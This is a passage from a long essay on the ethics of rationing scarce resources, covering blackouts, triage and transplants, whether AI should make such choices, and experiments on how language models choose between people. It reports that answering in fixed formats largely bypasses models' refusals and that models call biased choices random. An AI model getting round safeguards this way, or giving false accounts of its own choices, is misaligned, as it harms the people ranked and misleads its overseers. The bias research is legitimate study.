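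Saving the most lives is the easiest principle to defend because it counts every life equally, but it gets harder to defend when the lives differ. Persad and colleagues compare one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years with three 70-year-olds who might live 10 years each. Choosing the three would save more lives but half as many years of life, and they call the answer unclear. Emanuel and others proposed a similar framework for the Covid-19 pandemic, and *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that the framework's instruction to maximise benefits leaves open whether to count lives or years.

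Putting the worst off first requires deciding what counts as being worst off. Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest first, because it can give a scarce organ to someone who will barely benefit and ignores people who will be just as sick later. They think the worst off are those who have had the fewest years of life. Their "complete lives system" gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40. It also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses a lottery to choose between similar patients. *Combatting Covid-19* rejects this kind of ranking and argues that everyone counts equally, whatever their age or life expectancy. The complete lives system would also be hard to reconcile with the American civil-rights settlements on triage, which objected to strict age cut-offs.

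Programmers usually implement "worst off first" in an optimiser as a rule called leximin, which *Fairly Wired* (2025) applies to dividing electricity. The program makes the worst-served customer as well off as possible, then the next worst, and so on. Leximin gives the three districts equal turns if "worst served" means the most hours without power, but cuts power to C if it means the greatest medical danger. The programmer has to choose between these meanings even after everyone has agreed on the principle.

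The philosopher John Taurek gives the best-known defence of equal chances in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines having a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. If he had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin, which gives each person a 50% chance. He argues that five deaths are not a greater loss to anyone than one death, because each person loses only their own life. He would toss the coin even if there were fifty people on one side.

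The obvious objection is that a coin toss gives a group of fifty people the same chance as one person. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that numbers do matter, but that this doesn't mean one must always save the larger group. A weighted lottery is one way to hold both views. In a choice between five people and one, it would give the five a five-in-six chance of being saved.

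Taurek's argument also challenges the load-shedding formula, which adds up different people's losses. He thinks many mild headaches don't amount to anyone having a migraine. The $3 million cost of cutting C might consist of lost output and spoiled food spread over thousands of people, none of whom loses as much as a patient in A whose oxygen fails. Someone who compared people one at a time would not let that total outweigh the patient. But applying this method strictly would paralyse a utility, because almost any large circuit supplies someone for whom an outage is dangerous.

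Taurek's treatment of shared resources is more useful here. A Coast Guard captain can rescue either many people at the north end of an island or a few at the south end. He accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, provided it comes from a policy everyone could have agreed to in advance. If nobody knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, saving the larger group gives each person the best chance. But people who live in the south know the ship will always go north first. Taurek thinks they could fairly hold out for a more equal policy, a lower payment or some other compensation.

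The residents of district A are in the same position as the southerners. They know where they live, and under the least-cost rule they would lose power in every shortage. Ten similar shortages in a winter would leave A dark for 20 hours, while B and C would lose no power. A rule that A could accept would probably have to rotate the cuts among districts, include a penalty that rises with a district's past cuts (as in Kody and colleagues' simulation), or give A lower bills. It would also have to be written before the shortage, while there was still time to bargain.

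Two patients can't take turns on a ventilator the way districts can take turns without electricity, so New York's guidelines use a random draw. Persad and colleagues note that when a good can't be divided, treating people equally means giving them equal chances instead of equal amounts.

### Fair procedure where people disagree

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed "accountability for reasonableness", a framework that doesn't require agreement on any of these principles. It rests on the idea that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on fair principles, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a study protocol on health commissioning in England. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out the framework's four conditions, which would apply to an objective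 function as well as to a hospital budget.

The relevance condition requires decisions to rest on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. A utility could defend a higher weight for homes with medical devices, but would struggle to defend one for the districts where its directors live. The publicity condition would require it to publish the weights and the reasons for them, which it could do without revealing which circuits it plans to cut. The appeals condition gives people a way to challenge a decision and have it revised, and the enforcement condition makes someone responsible for ensuring that the other three are met.

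Appeals are nearly useless during a power cut, because a two-hour outage ends before anyone can hear a complaint about it. They can work in the months before, against the weights themselves, and afterwards, against the weights' effects. This is a strong reason for people to set the order of priority early and in public.

*The ethical canary* questions relying this heavily on procedure. People also disagree about what makes a process fair, and deciding which reasons are relevant requires a moral judgement. Persad and colleagues also hold that a fair procedure can't guarantee a just result. A commission could hold hearings, publish its reasons and still vote to cut district A every time. Rationing therefore also needs some limits on the outcome, such as California's ban on discriminating between customers who use water for the same purpose.

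### Whether the AI should choose

Speed is the most common argument for letting software decide. Optimisation with fairness terms can be too slow for an emergency, so Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, trained a model that can do the calculation in milliseconds, faster than any dispatcher could. But the model only speeds up a calculation whose fairness terms someone has already written, so speed is a reason to let a machine apply a rationing order but not to let it set one.

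Software can also be more consistent than people. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written for the French grid operator RTE, describes biases that affect control-room decisions. Operators can rely too much on the first information they see, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, or ignore bad news. A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, although a language model may not. But a consistent mistake hits the same people in every shortage, and in every city that bought the same software. Mistakes by different dispatchers are more likely to fall on different people.

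In the 1960s, committees in Seattle that allocated scarce dialysis machines favoured parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues recall critics' remark that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure". An optimiser has no personal ties to district C, and a councillor can't phone it to ask for a favour. But the Seattle committees' bias lay partly in their criteria, and a program with the same criteria would have reproduced it.

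In an opinion article for Utility Dive, the energy analyst Owens calls this danger "optimization without deliberation". He imagines a program that maximises economic output and so restores power to large warehouses before nursing homes. His example is hypothetical, but the least-cost rule treats district A the same way. Owens also warns that a forecast trained on low past consumption in poor neighbourhoods can justify continuing to underinvest in them.

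An AI could still reason about priorities better than any utility board, so the case for human authority has to hold even if it does. In 2020 Marot and colleagues argued that only humans could reasonably provide the responsibility and accountability that a grid needs. They also said AI lacked common sense and the ability to reason about causes, which is much less true now.

Part of that case is legitimacy, meaning that people have good reason to accept a decision even when it goes against them. Being right isn't enough to make a decision legitimate. A brilliant economist has no authority to set a city's water restrictions, but residents can vote out a water board whose restrictions they dislike. Persad and colleagues argue that the public must be able to understand, discuss and revise an allocation system.

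Defenders of automation can fairly answer that many existing lists don't meet this standard either, because engineers wrote them without public debate. If an AI drafted several sets of weights and showed how each would affect every district, and a commission then debated them and adopted one, the result would be more legitimate than a list one engineer wrote alone. Legitimacy is a reason for people to adopt the order, but they can use an AI to draft it.

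Accountability requires someone who can explain the decision, correct it and lose their job over it. A program can log every step it took, but it can't bear a penalty. Putting a person's name on the decision is not enough, because a dispatcher who approves a list of cuts without time to check it will take the blame for something they didn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone". Marot and colleagues warn that operators who rely heavily on a persuasive assistant can gradually lose their expertise. A utility that wants its dispatchers to be accountable therefore has to let them practise making cuts without the software.

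People can also hear objections, but a language model could take calls from 10,000 residents in an evening, while a hearing might get through 40. Those calls could reveal that a clinic's generator had failed long before a board found out. They would be pointless, though, if they couldn't change the decision, and if the model could change the objective function's weights in response, the districts with the most persistent callers would gain at the expense of people who are asleep, ill or without a phone. It would be better for the model to collect and sort the objections and for an official to decide what to do about them.

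### Cases the rule did not foresee

These arguments mostly support having people set the rule and a machine apply it. The machine supplies speed and consistency, while a public body remains answerable for the order of priority. Persad and colleagues add a caution by describing their own system as "not an algorithm, but a framework". A machine that only applies a rule lacks the room for judgement in individual cases that a framework leaves.

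Suppose a commission chooses the rule of least medical risk, so the program cuts district C, which has no homes with medical devices. On the morning of the shortage, a school in C takes in 60 residents of a flooded nursing home, several of them on oxygen, but the register still lists no medical devices there. The program would follow the rule exactly and endanger the kind of people the rule was meant to protect.

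Legal philosophers have argued about this problem for decades. H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers a car, but someone has to decide whether it covers a bicycle. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a Second World War truck that some local patriots want to mount in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet keeping it out would do nothing for the park's peace and quiet.

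The school resembles Hart's bicycle. The rule protects homes with medical devices, and treating a school full of patients as one is a way of applying it. A listed hospital that is empty for renovation is more like Fuller's truck. The rule clearly protects it, so cutting its power would depart from the rule, however sensible that might be. An AI could have delegated authority to make the first kind of decision within published limits but be required to escalate the second.

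Even the first kind does harm. The 60 megawatts must still be cut, so if the program spares C for the full two hours, it must cut another district. Cutting B would mean 80 device-home hours there. "If in doubt, spare them" is therefore an unsafe instruction, because every exception the program grants cuts off someone else's power. Telling the program to reduce medical harm at its own discretion is also inadequate, because it would then be setting priorities case by case, which was the commission's job.

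Escalation is usually better, and on a grid it can be cheap. The program could cut B for ten minutes while an operator telephones the school. Ten minutes without power would cost $80,000 in B, compared with $250,000 in C, and a device with a one-hour battery would keep working. The operator could then confirm the cut to C or choose another district. A patient who needs the last ventilator may not survive a ten-minute delay, so a hospital has to settle more of these questions beforehand.

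But the program can only escalate a problem it has detected. An ordinary optimiser returns an answer for whatever numbers it receives, and it treats a zero in the register like any other value. A language model that read the council's announcements might spot the school and alert the operator. This is a good reason to put a more capable AI in the control room, and the AI could do this without any power to change the cuts.

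If the operator doesn't answer within ten minutes, the program needs a fallback rule. It could keep B off, return to C or start equal turns, and each choice puts different people at risk. The commission should therefore choose the fallback along with the weights. After the shortage, the commission can also decide whether a school that takes in patients belongs on the register, so that the same question doesn't come up again next winter.

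## Case reports: rationing by people and by formula

The nursing-home patients in the last example were in danger because a register was out of date. Texas utilities had a similar problem in February 2021, when they cut power to gas facilities that were missing from their critical-load lists. The Texas blackouts are one of five real shortages in which it is fairly clear who decided what. People made the choices in three of them, a formula ranked the candidates in the other two, and no AI system ran the rationing in any of the five.

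| Case | Who set the order | Who declared the emergency | Who applied the order | Who could depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas blackouts, 2021 | Utilities, which spared customers on their critical-load lists | ERCOT | Utility control rooms | Utility control rooms |
| Memorial Medical Center, 2005 | Doctors, during the flood | Hospital leaders, under an incident commander | Staff on the wards and at the helipad | Staff, patient by patient |
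| Cape Town drought, 2018 | The city government | The city government | Households, under threat of fines and restricted meters | City officials, who could raise a large household's limit |
| Stanford vaccines, 2020 | A hospital committee | Nobody; doses were scarce from the first delivery | A formula | Hospital leaders, who did so after a protest |
| UK liver transplants, since 2018 | The national transplant service | Nobody; the shortage is permanent | A formula | Surgeons, who can decline a liver but not redirect it |

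### Texas, February 2021

ERCOT's operators ordered the first cut, of 1,000 megawatts, at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), power plants then failed faster than the operators could reduce demand. By 1:51 the frequency had fallen below 59.4 hertz, the level at which protective relays on power plants start a nine-minute timer. If the timer had run out, plants producing about 17,000 megawatts would have disconnected, and the whole grid might have collapsed. ERCOT ordered another 6,500 megawatts of cuts within about five minutes, and the frequency climbed back above that level after four minutes and 23 seconds.

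By seven that evening the cuts had reached 20,000 megawatts. Together with smaller cuts in neighbouring grids, they were the largest controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days.

FERC and NERC judged that the grid operators were right to order the cuts. The people with authority to declare the emergency did so in time, and most of the trouble came from the utilities' plans for carrying out the order.

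Those plans assumed much smaller cuts, which utilities could rotate. ERCOT's rules reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic relays, and utilities also spare critical loads. The ordered cuts were between 14% and 28% of peak demand, so many utilities had too few circuits left to rotate the outages. Operators had to disconnect some relay circuits by hand, which used up part of the grid's automatic protection when the grid was most at risk. Operators also had less practice than usual, because ERCOT had skipped its load-shedding drills that winter during the pandemic.

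Incomplete critical-load lists made the shortage worse. A gas facility got protection only if its owner had notified the local utility, and most of the production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the lists. Utilities therefore cut power to some of the sites that supplied fuel to power plants. Texas's application form for critical status excluded "field services", which may have deterred gas producers from applying. FERC and NERC had recommended a review of critical gas sites after a smaller event in 2011.

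It is hard to say how much difference this made. Loss of power caused a little over a fifth of the fall in gas production, but that figure includes sites that lost power because of storm damage. Freezing did more harm. The cuts worsened a shortage that the cold had started, since 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had failed or reduced their output before anyone ordered a cut.

Denton, a city north of Dallas, lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations, which most priority lists would protect. If a shortage is deep enough, a priority list cannot protect everyone on it.

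Senate Bill 3, which became law in Texas on 8 June 2021, required two state agencies to write joint rules on which gas facilities count as critical. Only facilities ready to run in extreme weather can qualify. The law also requires load-shedding drills every summer and winter, and a yearly map of the state's electricity supply chain. Before the storm, a gas site's place on the critical list depended on whether its owner had sent in a form. Public agencies now have to identify the sites that matter, which is a better way to set priorities whether a person or a program applies them.

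### Who died and who lost power

The state's final count was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal's *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246* (2022) lists 161 from cold and 25 from worsened illness, such as interrupted dialysis or oxygen treatment. Another 22 people died on icy roads, 19 from carbon monoxide and 10 from injuries in fires. The true number may be much higher. When the official count was 151, BuzzFeed estimated that the real toll was four or five times as high, or roughly 600 to 750 (Texas Tribune, 2022). Neither figure separates deaths caused by ordered cuts from those caused by broken power lines or the cold itself.

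*Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) reports neighbourhood outage figures from Austin's city-owned utility for the morning of 16 February. Only 8% of customers downtown had lost power, compared with 62% to 77% in two areas of East Austin where low-income Black and Latino residents have historically lived. But the areas where 89% to 100% of customers had lost power included some wealthy suburbs, and income did not predict outages across the whole city.

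Austin's utility explained that it had spared circuits with hospitals and emergency call centres, which kept the power on for their neighbours too. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, called those neighbours "essentially freeloading". The explanation is plausible for downtown Austin but not for the pattern across the state. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah et al., 2023) estimates outages from satellite images of lights at night, using areas that typically have fewer than 2,000 residents. About 33% of people in the areas with the largest minority populations lost power, compared with 18% to 19% in mostly white areas. Having a hospital, fire station or similar facility nearby reduced the chance of an outage by only about 16%, too little to explain the gap.

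An earlier satellite report, published by The Rockefeller Foundation, put the figures at 47% and 10% to 11%. The later estimate is probably better because Shah and colleagues checked it against utility records and a network of voltage sensors. Their method still missed about a quarter of the places in Houston where the sensors detected an outage.

Surveys also found a racial gap in how long outages lasted. For *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023) surveyed 753 households by telephone. After adjusting for income, housing and how severe the freeze was, they estimated that Black households went without power for 58.6 hours and white households for 34.8. People were recalling events from five months earlier, but faulty memory alone is unlikely to explain a difference of a whole day.

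The studies disagree about income. Grineski and colleagues found no effect of income on how long outages lasted. *The 2021 Texas Power Crisis* (Flores, McBrien and colleagues, 2022) compared whole counties and found worse outages where more Hispanic people lived, but no link to poverty. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) found larger and longer outages among low-income groups in Harris County, which includes most of Houston. Shah and colleagues studied the whole state and found that, after adjusting for other factors, higher income went with a greater chance of losing power, especially in areas with large minority populations.

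Some of this disagreement probably comes from what each team measured. A county average hides differences between neighbourhoods, and Houston may not resemble the rest of Texas. None of the studies can fully separate the utilities' choices from storm damage, so they are better evidence that the burden was unequal than that the priority lists caused the inequality. Utilities could help settle the question by publishing which circuits they cut and when. The utilities serving San Antonio and Houston declined to give Skibell and Lee neighbourhood figures. The head of the Dallas utility told legislators that outages there had been roughly even between the historically Black south and the historically white north, but the company had no breakdown by postcode.

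### Memorial Medical Center, 2005

Texas utilities had lists to follow, but staff at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans had to invent an order of priority after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. The building held more than 2,000 people, 244 of them patients. The physician and journalist Sheri Fink told NPR, in an interview carried by Texas Public Radio (2013), that the hospital had plans for hurricanes, floods, power failures and evacuations but was not prepared for all of them at once.

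Doctors first agreed to evacuate newborns and intensive-care patients early, because the heat put them at greatest risk. As the rescue dragged on, they decided that patients who could walk would go first and the sickest last. They also put patients with do-not-resuscitate orders at the back, although such an order is only an instruction not to restart a patient's heart and doesn't indicate whether the patient wants to be rescued. The doctor who suggested this believed that the law reserved these orders for people with terminal or irreversible conditions, according to Human Life Review, an anti-abortion journal. The journal describes an elderly woman who was already being evacuated when someone noticed her order and moved other patients ahead of her.

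Some of the patients who remained died after staff injected them with drugs. In its summary of Fink's investigation, ProPublica reported that staff had injected more patients than previously known, and that some of them were not close to death. A grand jury declined to indict a surgeon accused of murdering four patients. She said she had been trying to relieve suffering.

The order was not obviously wrong, since carrying one very sick patient to a helicopter took time and many people, and moving the others first might have saved more lives. But the same exhausted people set the order, applied it and made exceptions to it, and nobody outside the building could review what they did. Crisis standards of care are now meant to prevent this by fixing the criteria beforehand and giving the choice to someone who is not treating the patient.

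We cannot tell from Memorial how many people would have lived under a different order. Fink's account of what happened also depends partly on memory. She conducted more than 500 interviews, but she was not there during the flood and began her research about a year and a half later.

### Cape Town, 2018

Cape Town's drought developed slowly enough for the city to publish its plans. In October 2017, after three years of low rainfall, the office of the city's executive director for safety and security drew up a Critical Water Shortages Disaster Plan. *Climate change adaptation and local government* describes the plan's three phases as rationing, disaster restrictions and full-scale disaster. The plan's principles included giving every person enough water to drink and stay healthy, and keeping health and security services running.

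The second phase would begin on "Day Zero", the city's name for the day the dams fell to 13.5% of their capacity. The city would then turn off most taps, and residents would queue at about 200 guarded sites for 25 litres a day each. To avoid this, the city limited each person to 87 litres a day and then, in early 2018, to 50. When the mayor, Patricia de Lille, announced the lower limit, she said that 60% of residents were "callously" using more than 87 litres, as Engineering News' *Cape Town cuts water allowance to daily 50 litres* reported.

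Water meters measure what a household uses, so the city had to turn a per-person limit into a household limit. FutureLearn gives the household maximum as 10,500 litres a month. That is about 87 litres a day for each person in a family of four but only 44 in a household of eight, so the larger household would need an official to raise its limit. Households that used too much faced fines or a meter that restricted their supply. The city also published an online map of each home's consumption and a running record of dam levels, so residents could check the mayor's warnings against the figures.

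The forecast date for Day Zero changed repeatedly, and Africa Renewal lists 11 May, 1 June and 9 July. In March 2018 the leader of the party that governed the city, who held no post in the city's government, announced that Day Zero was unlikely to come that year. It was postponed to an unspecified date in 2019, according to the World Economic Forum (2018), and the taps stayed on.

Residents roughly halved their water use, but no one can tell how much of that came from the limits, the fines, the public map or fear of Day Zero. Farmers also gave up water, and rain returned that winter. Some people in the poorest townships already used 25 litres a day or less, so the restrictions did not require them to use less. The city never had to test the second phase of its plan, in which nearly four million people would have depended on the collection sites.

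Still, Cape Town's approach had an advantage over the other cases because the city told people the rule in time to act on it and let each household choose which uses of water to give up. A utility that forecasts a power shortage can do something similar by asking homes to stay under a limit before it cuts off whole circuits.

### The Stanford vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had to decide which of its staff would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. A committee chose to rank employees with a formula, which did not use machine learning. PBS describes it as a set of rules that combined an employee's age, features of the job and public-health guidance.

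The list included only seven of more than 1,300 residents, doctors in training who regularly treated Covid-19 patients. Some senior staff who were working from home ranked above them. In an email quoted by Palo Alto Online (2020), residents said the formula gave points for a staff member's assigned "location", such as a nursing unit. Residents rotate between units and had no assigned location, so they got no points for it. They also received fewer points because they were young.

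Both problems came from using information for a purpose it did not suit. Residents had a blank location because they worked in many places, but the formula treated the blank as a lack of exposure to the virus. Age predicts who among the public will die of Covid-19, but it is a poor guide to who will catch it at work. An epidemiologist quoted in Government Technology pointed out that a 68-year-old radiologist and executives working from home could rank above 29-year-old residents in the emergency department.

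Anyone who had counted the residents on the list would have seen that something was wrong. By some accounts, hospital leaders noticed before vaccinations began. The blog SorryWatch dates this to Tuesday 15 December, three days before the first injections. Residents also contacted the vaccine task force, which allegedly left the list unchanged. If these accounts are right, the hospital's main failure was that nobody who knew about the error used the authority to correct it.

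That Friday, about 100 residents and fellows protested at an event meant to celebrate the first vaccinations. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reported that a manager told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work". Blaming the algorithm was misleading, because people had chosen its inputs and decided to use its output. Stanford apologised, dropped the formula and gave residents more doses, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*. One resident told the newspaper that residents and even department chairs had been left out of the original decision.

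The hospital would not discuss the formula, so the explanation of its errors rests largely on the residents' emails and press reports. The case also cannot show how often such formulas go wrong, because a hospital whose formula worked would not have made the news. This error was unusually easy to correct because the people it harmed were doctors who worked in the building, could see who was on the list and knew whom to complain to.

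### The UK liver score

The UK's score for allocating livers was tested far more than Stanford's formula, and critics object mainly to what its designers built it to do. Before 2018, the UK offered donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by need. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with a national ranking for most adults. Its Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info.

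NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as the patient's expected survival over the next five years with a liver from this donor, minus their expected survival over the same period on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

The choice of a five-year window can determine who ranks first for a transplant. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 30-year-old would live 3.8 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, a benefit of 0.8 years. A 62-year-old would live 2.0 years without one and 4.2 with one, a benefit of 2.2 years, and therefore ranks first. Over 20 years, the younger patient might live 6 years without a transplant and 17 with one, a benefit of 11, while the older patient might live 2.5 without one and 11 with one, a benefit of 8.5. The younger patient now ranks first, although nothing about either patient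 has changed. A five-year window caps the measured benefit at five years, so it excludes the decades that a young person might gain beyond that.

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that, after the score came into use, livers that would previously have gone to younger patients went to older ones. Death rates became equal across age groups, and fewer people died after a short time on the waiting list. Someone who wants to prevent deaths in the near future would call this a success, but someone who thinks the young have the most to lose would not. Choosing how far ahead the score predicts meant choosing between saving lives and saving years of life, a question on which philosophers disagree.

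The scheme's defenders can point out that younger patients waited longer even before 2018. The score was also seriously tested. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues built the two survival models from national records. They then simulated allocation by need alone, by survival after a transplant alone and by the combined score, with patients whose records had not gone into the models. A test like this can show whether the predictions are accurate, but not whether five years is the right period, which is a moral choice.

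The transplant service has since updated the estimates behind the score, simulated the results, and opened the scheme to a public review. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), written more than seven years after the scheme began, patient groups asked for peer review of the algorithm and a clearer explanation of it, because they still could not tell how much weight each factor carried. They also wanted the committee that monitors the scheme to continue, with patients taking part.

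Comparing the years before and after 2018 cannot separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes in medicine or in who joined the list. Patients' complaints about transparency do not prove that the weights are wrong.

### What an AI operator would change

An AI operator could have prevented some of these failures. With access to records of gas sites and electricity customers, it could have compared them months before the Texas storm and alerted utilities to the sites missing from their lists. At Memorial, if it still had electricity, fatigue would not have impaired it, and it could have explained to the doctors what a do-not-resuscitate order means. It could also have quickly counted the residents on Stanford's list. None of this requires letting the AI decide who goes without, because in each case it would only give information to the people in charge.

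Other failures would have remained. Texas utilities ran short of circuits to rotate, which better software could not have fixed that night. Stanford's leaders may have known about the error for days, so another warning might have made no difference. A more accurate AI given the UK's five-year objective would have been better at finding the patients with the most to gain in five years, which would not have helped younger patients.

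Automation would make missing information more dangerous because it would repeat the same mistake in every shortage and leave people less time to notice it. In Texas, cutting power to a gas site could reduce the supply of electricity and force another cut. A program that worked through the same incomplete list in seconds would have sped up that cycle.

During the same storm, two grid companies in the neighbouring Southwest Power Pool contacted gas companies before cutting power to their sites. The grid companies either spared the sites or confirmed that the sites had their own generators. An AI could make hundreds of these calls at once, and this would probably be its most useful job in such an emergency, but a program instructed only to apply the list would not make any.

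Somebody must then be able to act on the answers. If the AI finds that a listed circuit feeds a gas plant, a named person at the utility should have the authority to take it off the list at once and the duty to choose what to cut instead. Stanford's residents had to protest before anyone changed their ranking. Households in a blackout have no such opportunity, and many won't know there is a list.

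## Experiments on how AI models choose between people

No AI system ran the rationing in Texas, Cape Town or the other three cases, so evidence on how one would choose between people has to come from experiments. In most of them, researchers give a language model short descriptions of people and ask who should get a kidney, a home or urgent care. They usually don't give the model a rationing rule, so the results are most useful for predicting what a model would do in cases that a rationing rule doesn't cover.

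### Paired cases and forced choice

Paired cases are two test cases that are identical except for one feature. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026), for example, uses generated pairs of patients who are equally ill and have the same story but differ in one demographic trait. If a model treats the two differently, the cause is either that trait or chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers have to repeat the test many times to rule out chance.

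In a forced choice, the model sees the candidates together and must pick one. This reveals preferences that would stay hidden if the model could decline. But it removes options a real operator would have, such as drawing lots, asking for more information or calling a supervisor.

When a model must choose between candidates who are alike in everything that matters, a random draw, as in New York's guidelines, would favour nobody.

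### KillBench

The largest of these experiments is White Circle's *KillBench*, published in April 2026. It covers more than 1.35 million trials on 15 models from nine developers, in six languages. Each of its 20 scenarios describes four people who differ only in one trait, such as nationality, religion or body type. The model has to pick one of them, in some scenarios as a military target and in others during a rescue. A model with no preference would pick each person about 25% of the time.

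All 15 models departed from that baseline by more than chance would explain. In White Circle's *Factory Robot* scenario, a robot can push only three of four workers clear of an explosion, so the baseline risk of death is 25%. Russians were 36% more likely than the baseline to die, which would be about 34% of the time. White Circle also describes Nigerians as 39% more likely to survive. Survival can't rise by 39% from a baseline of 75%, so this can only mean that the models left Nigerians behind 39% less often, or about 15% of the time.

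Among religious groups, the models targeted atheists, Scientologists and Satanists most, while Jewish people were among the best protected. People with no phone did far worse than owners of any brand of phone. Few officials would think to check for bias against people without phones, yet a utility's customer records could easily show which households have no phone number on file.

Models often described their choice as random when it was not. Some picked the same religion or nationality more than 40% of the time over hundreds of runs.

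White Circle ran every test with the model answering in ordinary prose, and again with the model required to answer in a fixed format that other software could read. The table shows how often five of the models refused to choose.

| Model | Rescue, prose | Rescue, fixed format | Military, prose | Military, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
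| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 19% | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3% | 33% | 1% | 66% |

Fixed formats are standard when a model passes its answers to other programs, as it would in a control room. White Circle says these formats largely bypass a model's safety training, though it notes that Anthropic's 4.5 models still refused harmful requests. That exception holds for the military scenarios, but in the rescue scenarios, which are much closer to rationing, Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused in prose and practically never in the fixed format. Kimi K2.5, by contrast, refused more often in the fixed format. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that declines to choose between patients in a chat window will also decline inside the hospital's software.

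These figures warrant caution. White Circle sells automated stress tests for AI models, so it gains if customers worry about hidden bias, although it has published its code, prompts and data for others to check. Its most striking claim, that one Qwen model is ten times more likely to kill a person with a particular set of eight traits, is an estimate based on the separate effect of each trait.

### Whether forced choice predicts real use

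Under the published prompt for the robot scenario, the model "MUST give a concrete answer" and must not say that it cannot choose. The prompt also describes the scenario as a thought experiment for AI safety research. A real utility would give its software a rule, and its customers would differ in many ways at once, most of them more relevant than nationality. So a small preference that decides a perfect tie might never affect a choice between a hospital and a car park.

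However, ordinary software can force a model to choose, even if nobody intended that. If a load-shedding tool has a field for the next circuit to cut and no option to answer "ask the operator", the model has to name a circuit.

Tests that are obviously about bias may also understate it. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, asked 14 models to divide funds between people appealing for help. When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. When Lukk disguised the test, bias was several times greater, though still small overall. Its direction also depended on the format, with models favouring minorities when they rated people one at a time but penalising some groups when they ranked people side by side. Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, similarly found that models' choices varied with whether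 the dilemma was about protecting people or harming them.

KillBench's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed system would discriminate, or even against whom. They are better evidence that a model has preferences that can determine its choice when it has no other basis for choosing.

In Lukk's tests, the framing of a claimant's story affected the models' choices about ten times as much as demographic traits did, and this effect was consistent across models and formats. A utility that let a model read customers' pleas for exemption might therefore favour people who can present themselves as deserving, even if it had removed every name.

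### Who gets the kidney

In some experiments, the candidates differ in ways that many people do think relevant. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave nine models the same choices that earlier researchers had given to people. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the main test, each model went through 14 pairs of patients 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants.

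When the patients differed in only one trait, the models mostly made the same choice as the human majority, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. But people favoured the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

The models' choices differed more from people's when traits conflicted. In a second test, 289 people compared eight kinds of patient, and each model did the same 30 times. People generally put age ahead of drinking, so they would choose a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker in the same health. Many models did the opposite. Some always decided by a single trait. Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, and both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People might choose the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

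In cases that researchers designed to divide opinion, models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list. Nobody had told the models to favour patients who would work more, a criterion close to the judgements of social worth that critics attacked in Seattle's dialysis committees.

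The models were also undecided much less often than people. About 17% of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's choices. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the scenarios, while models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

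Further training helped in part. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 77% of those people's other decisions, up from 58% before fine-tuning. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well. The fine-tuned models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

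The cases were simplified, and the human participants came mainly from Western, educated populations. Matching their choices is also a doubtful goal, because a majority of survey participants has no more authority to set a transplant policy than a language model does.

### Patients whose habits made them ill

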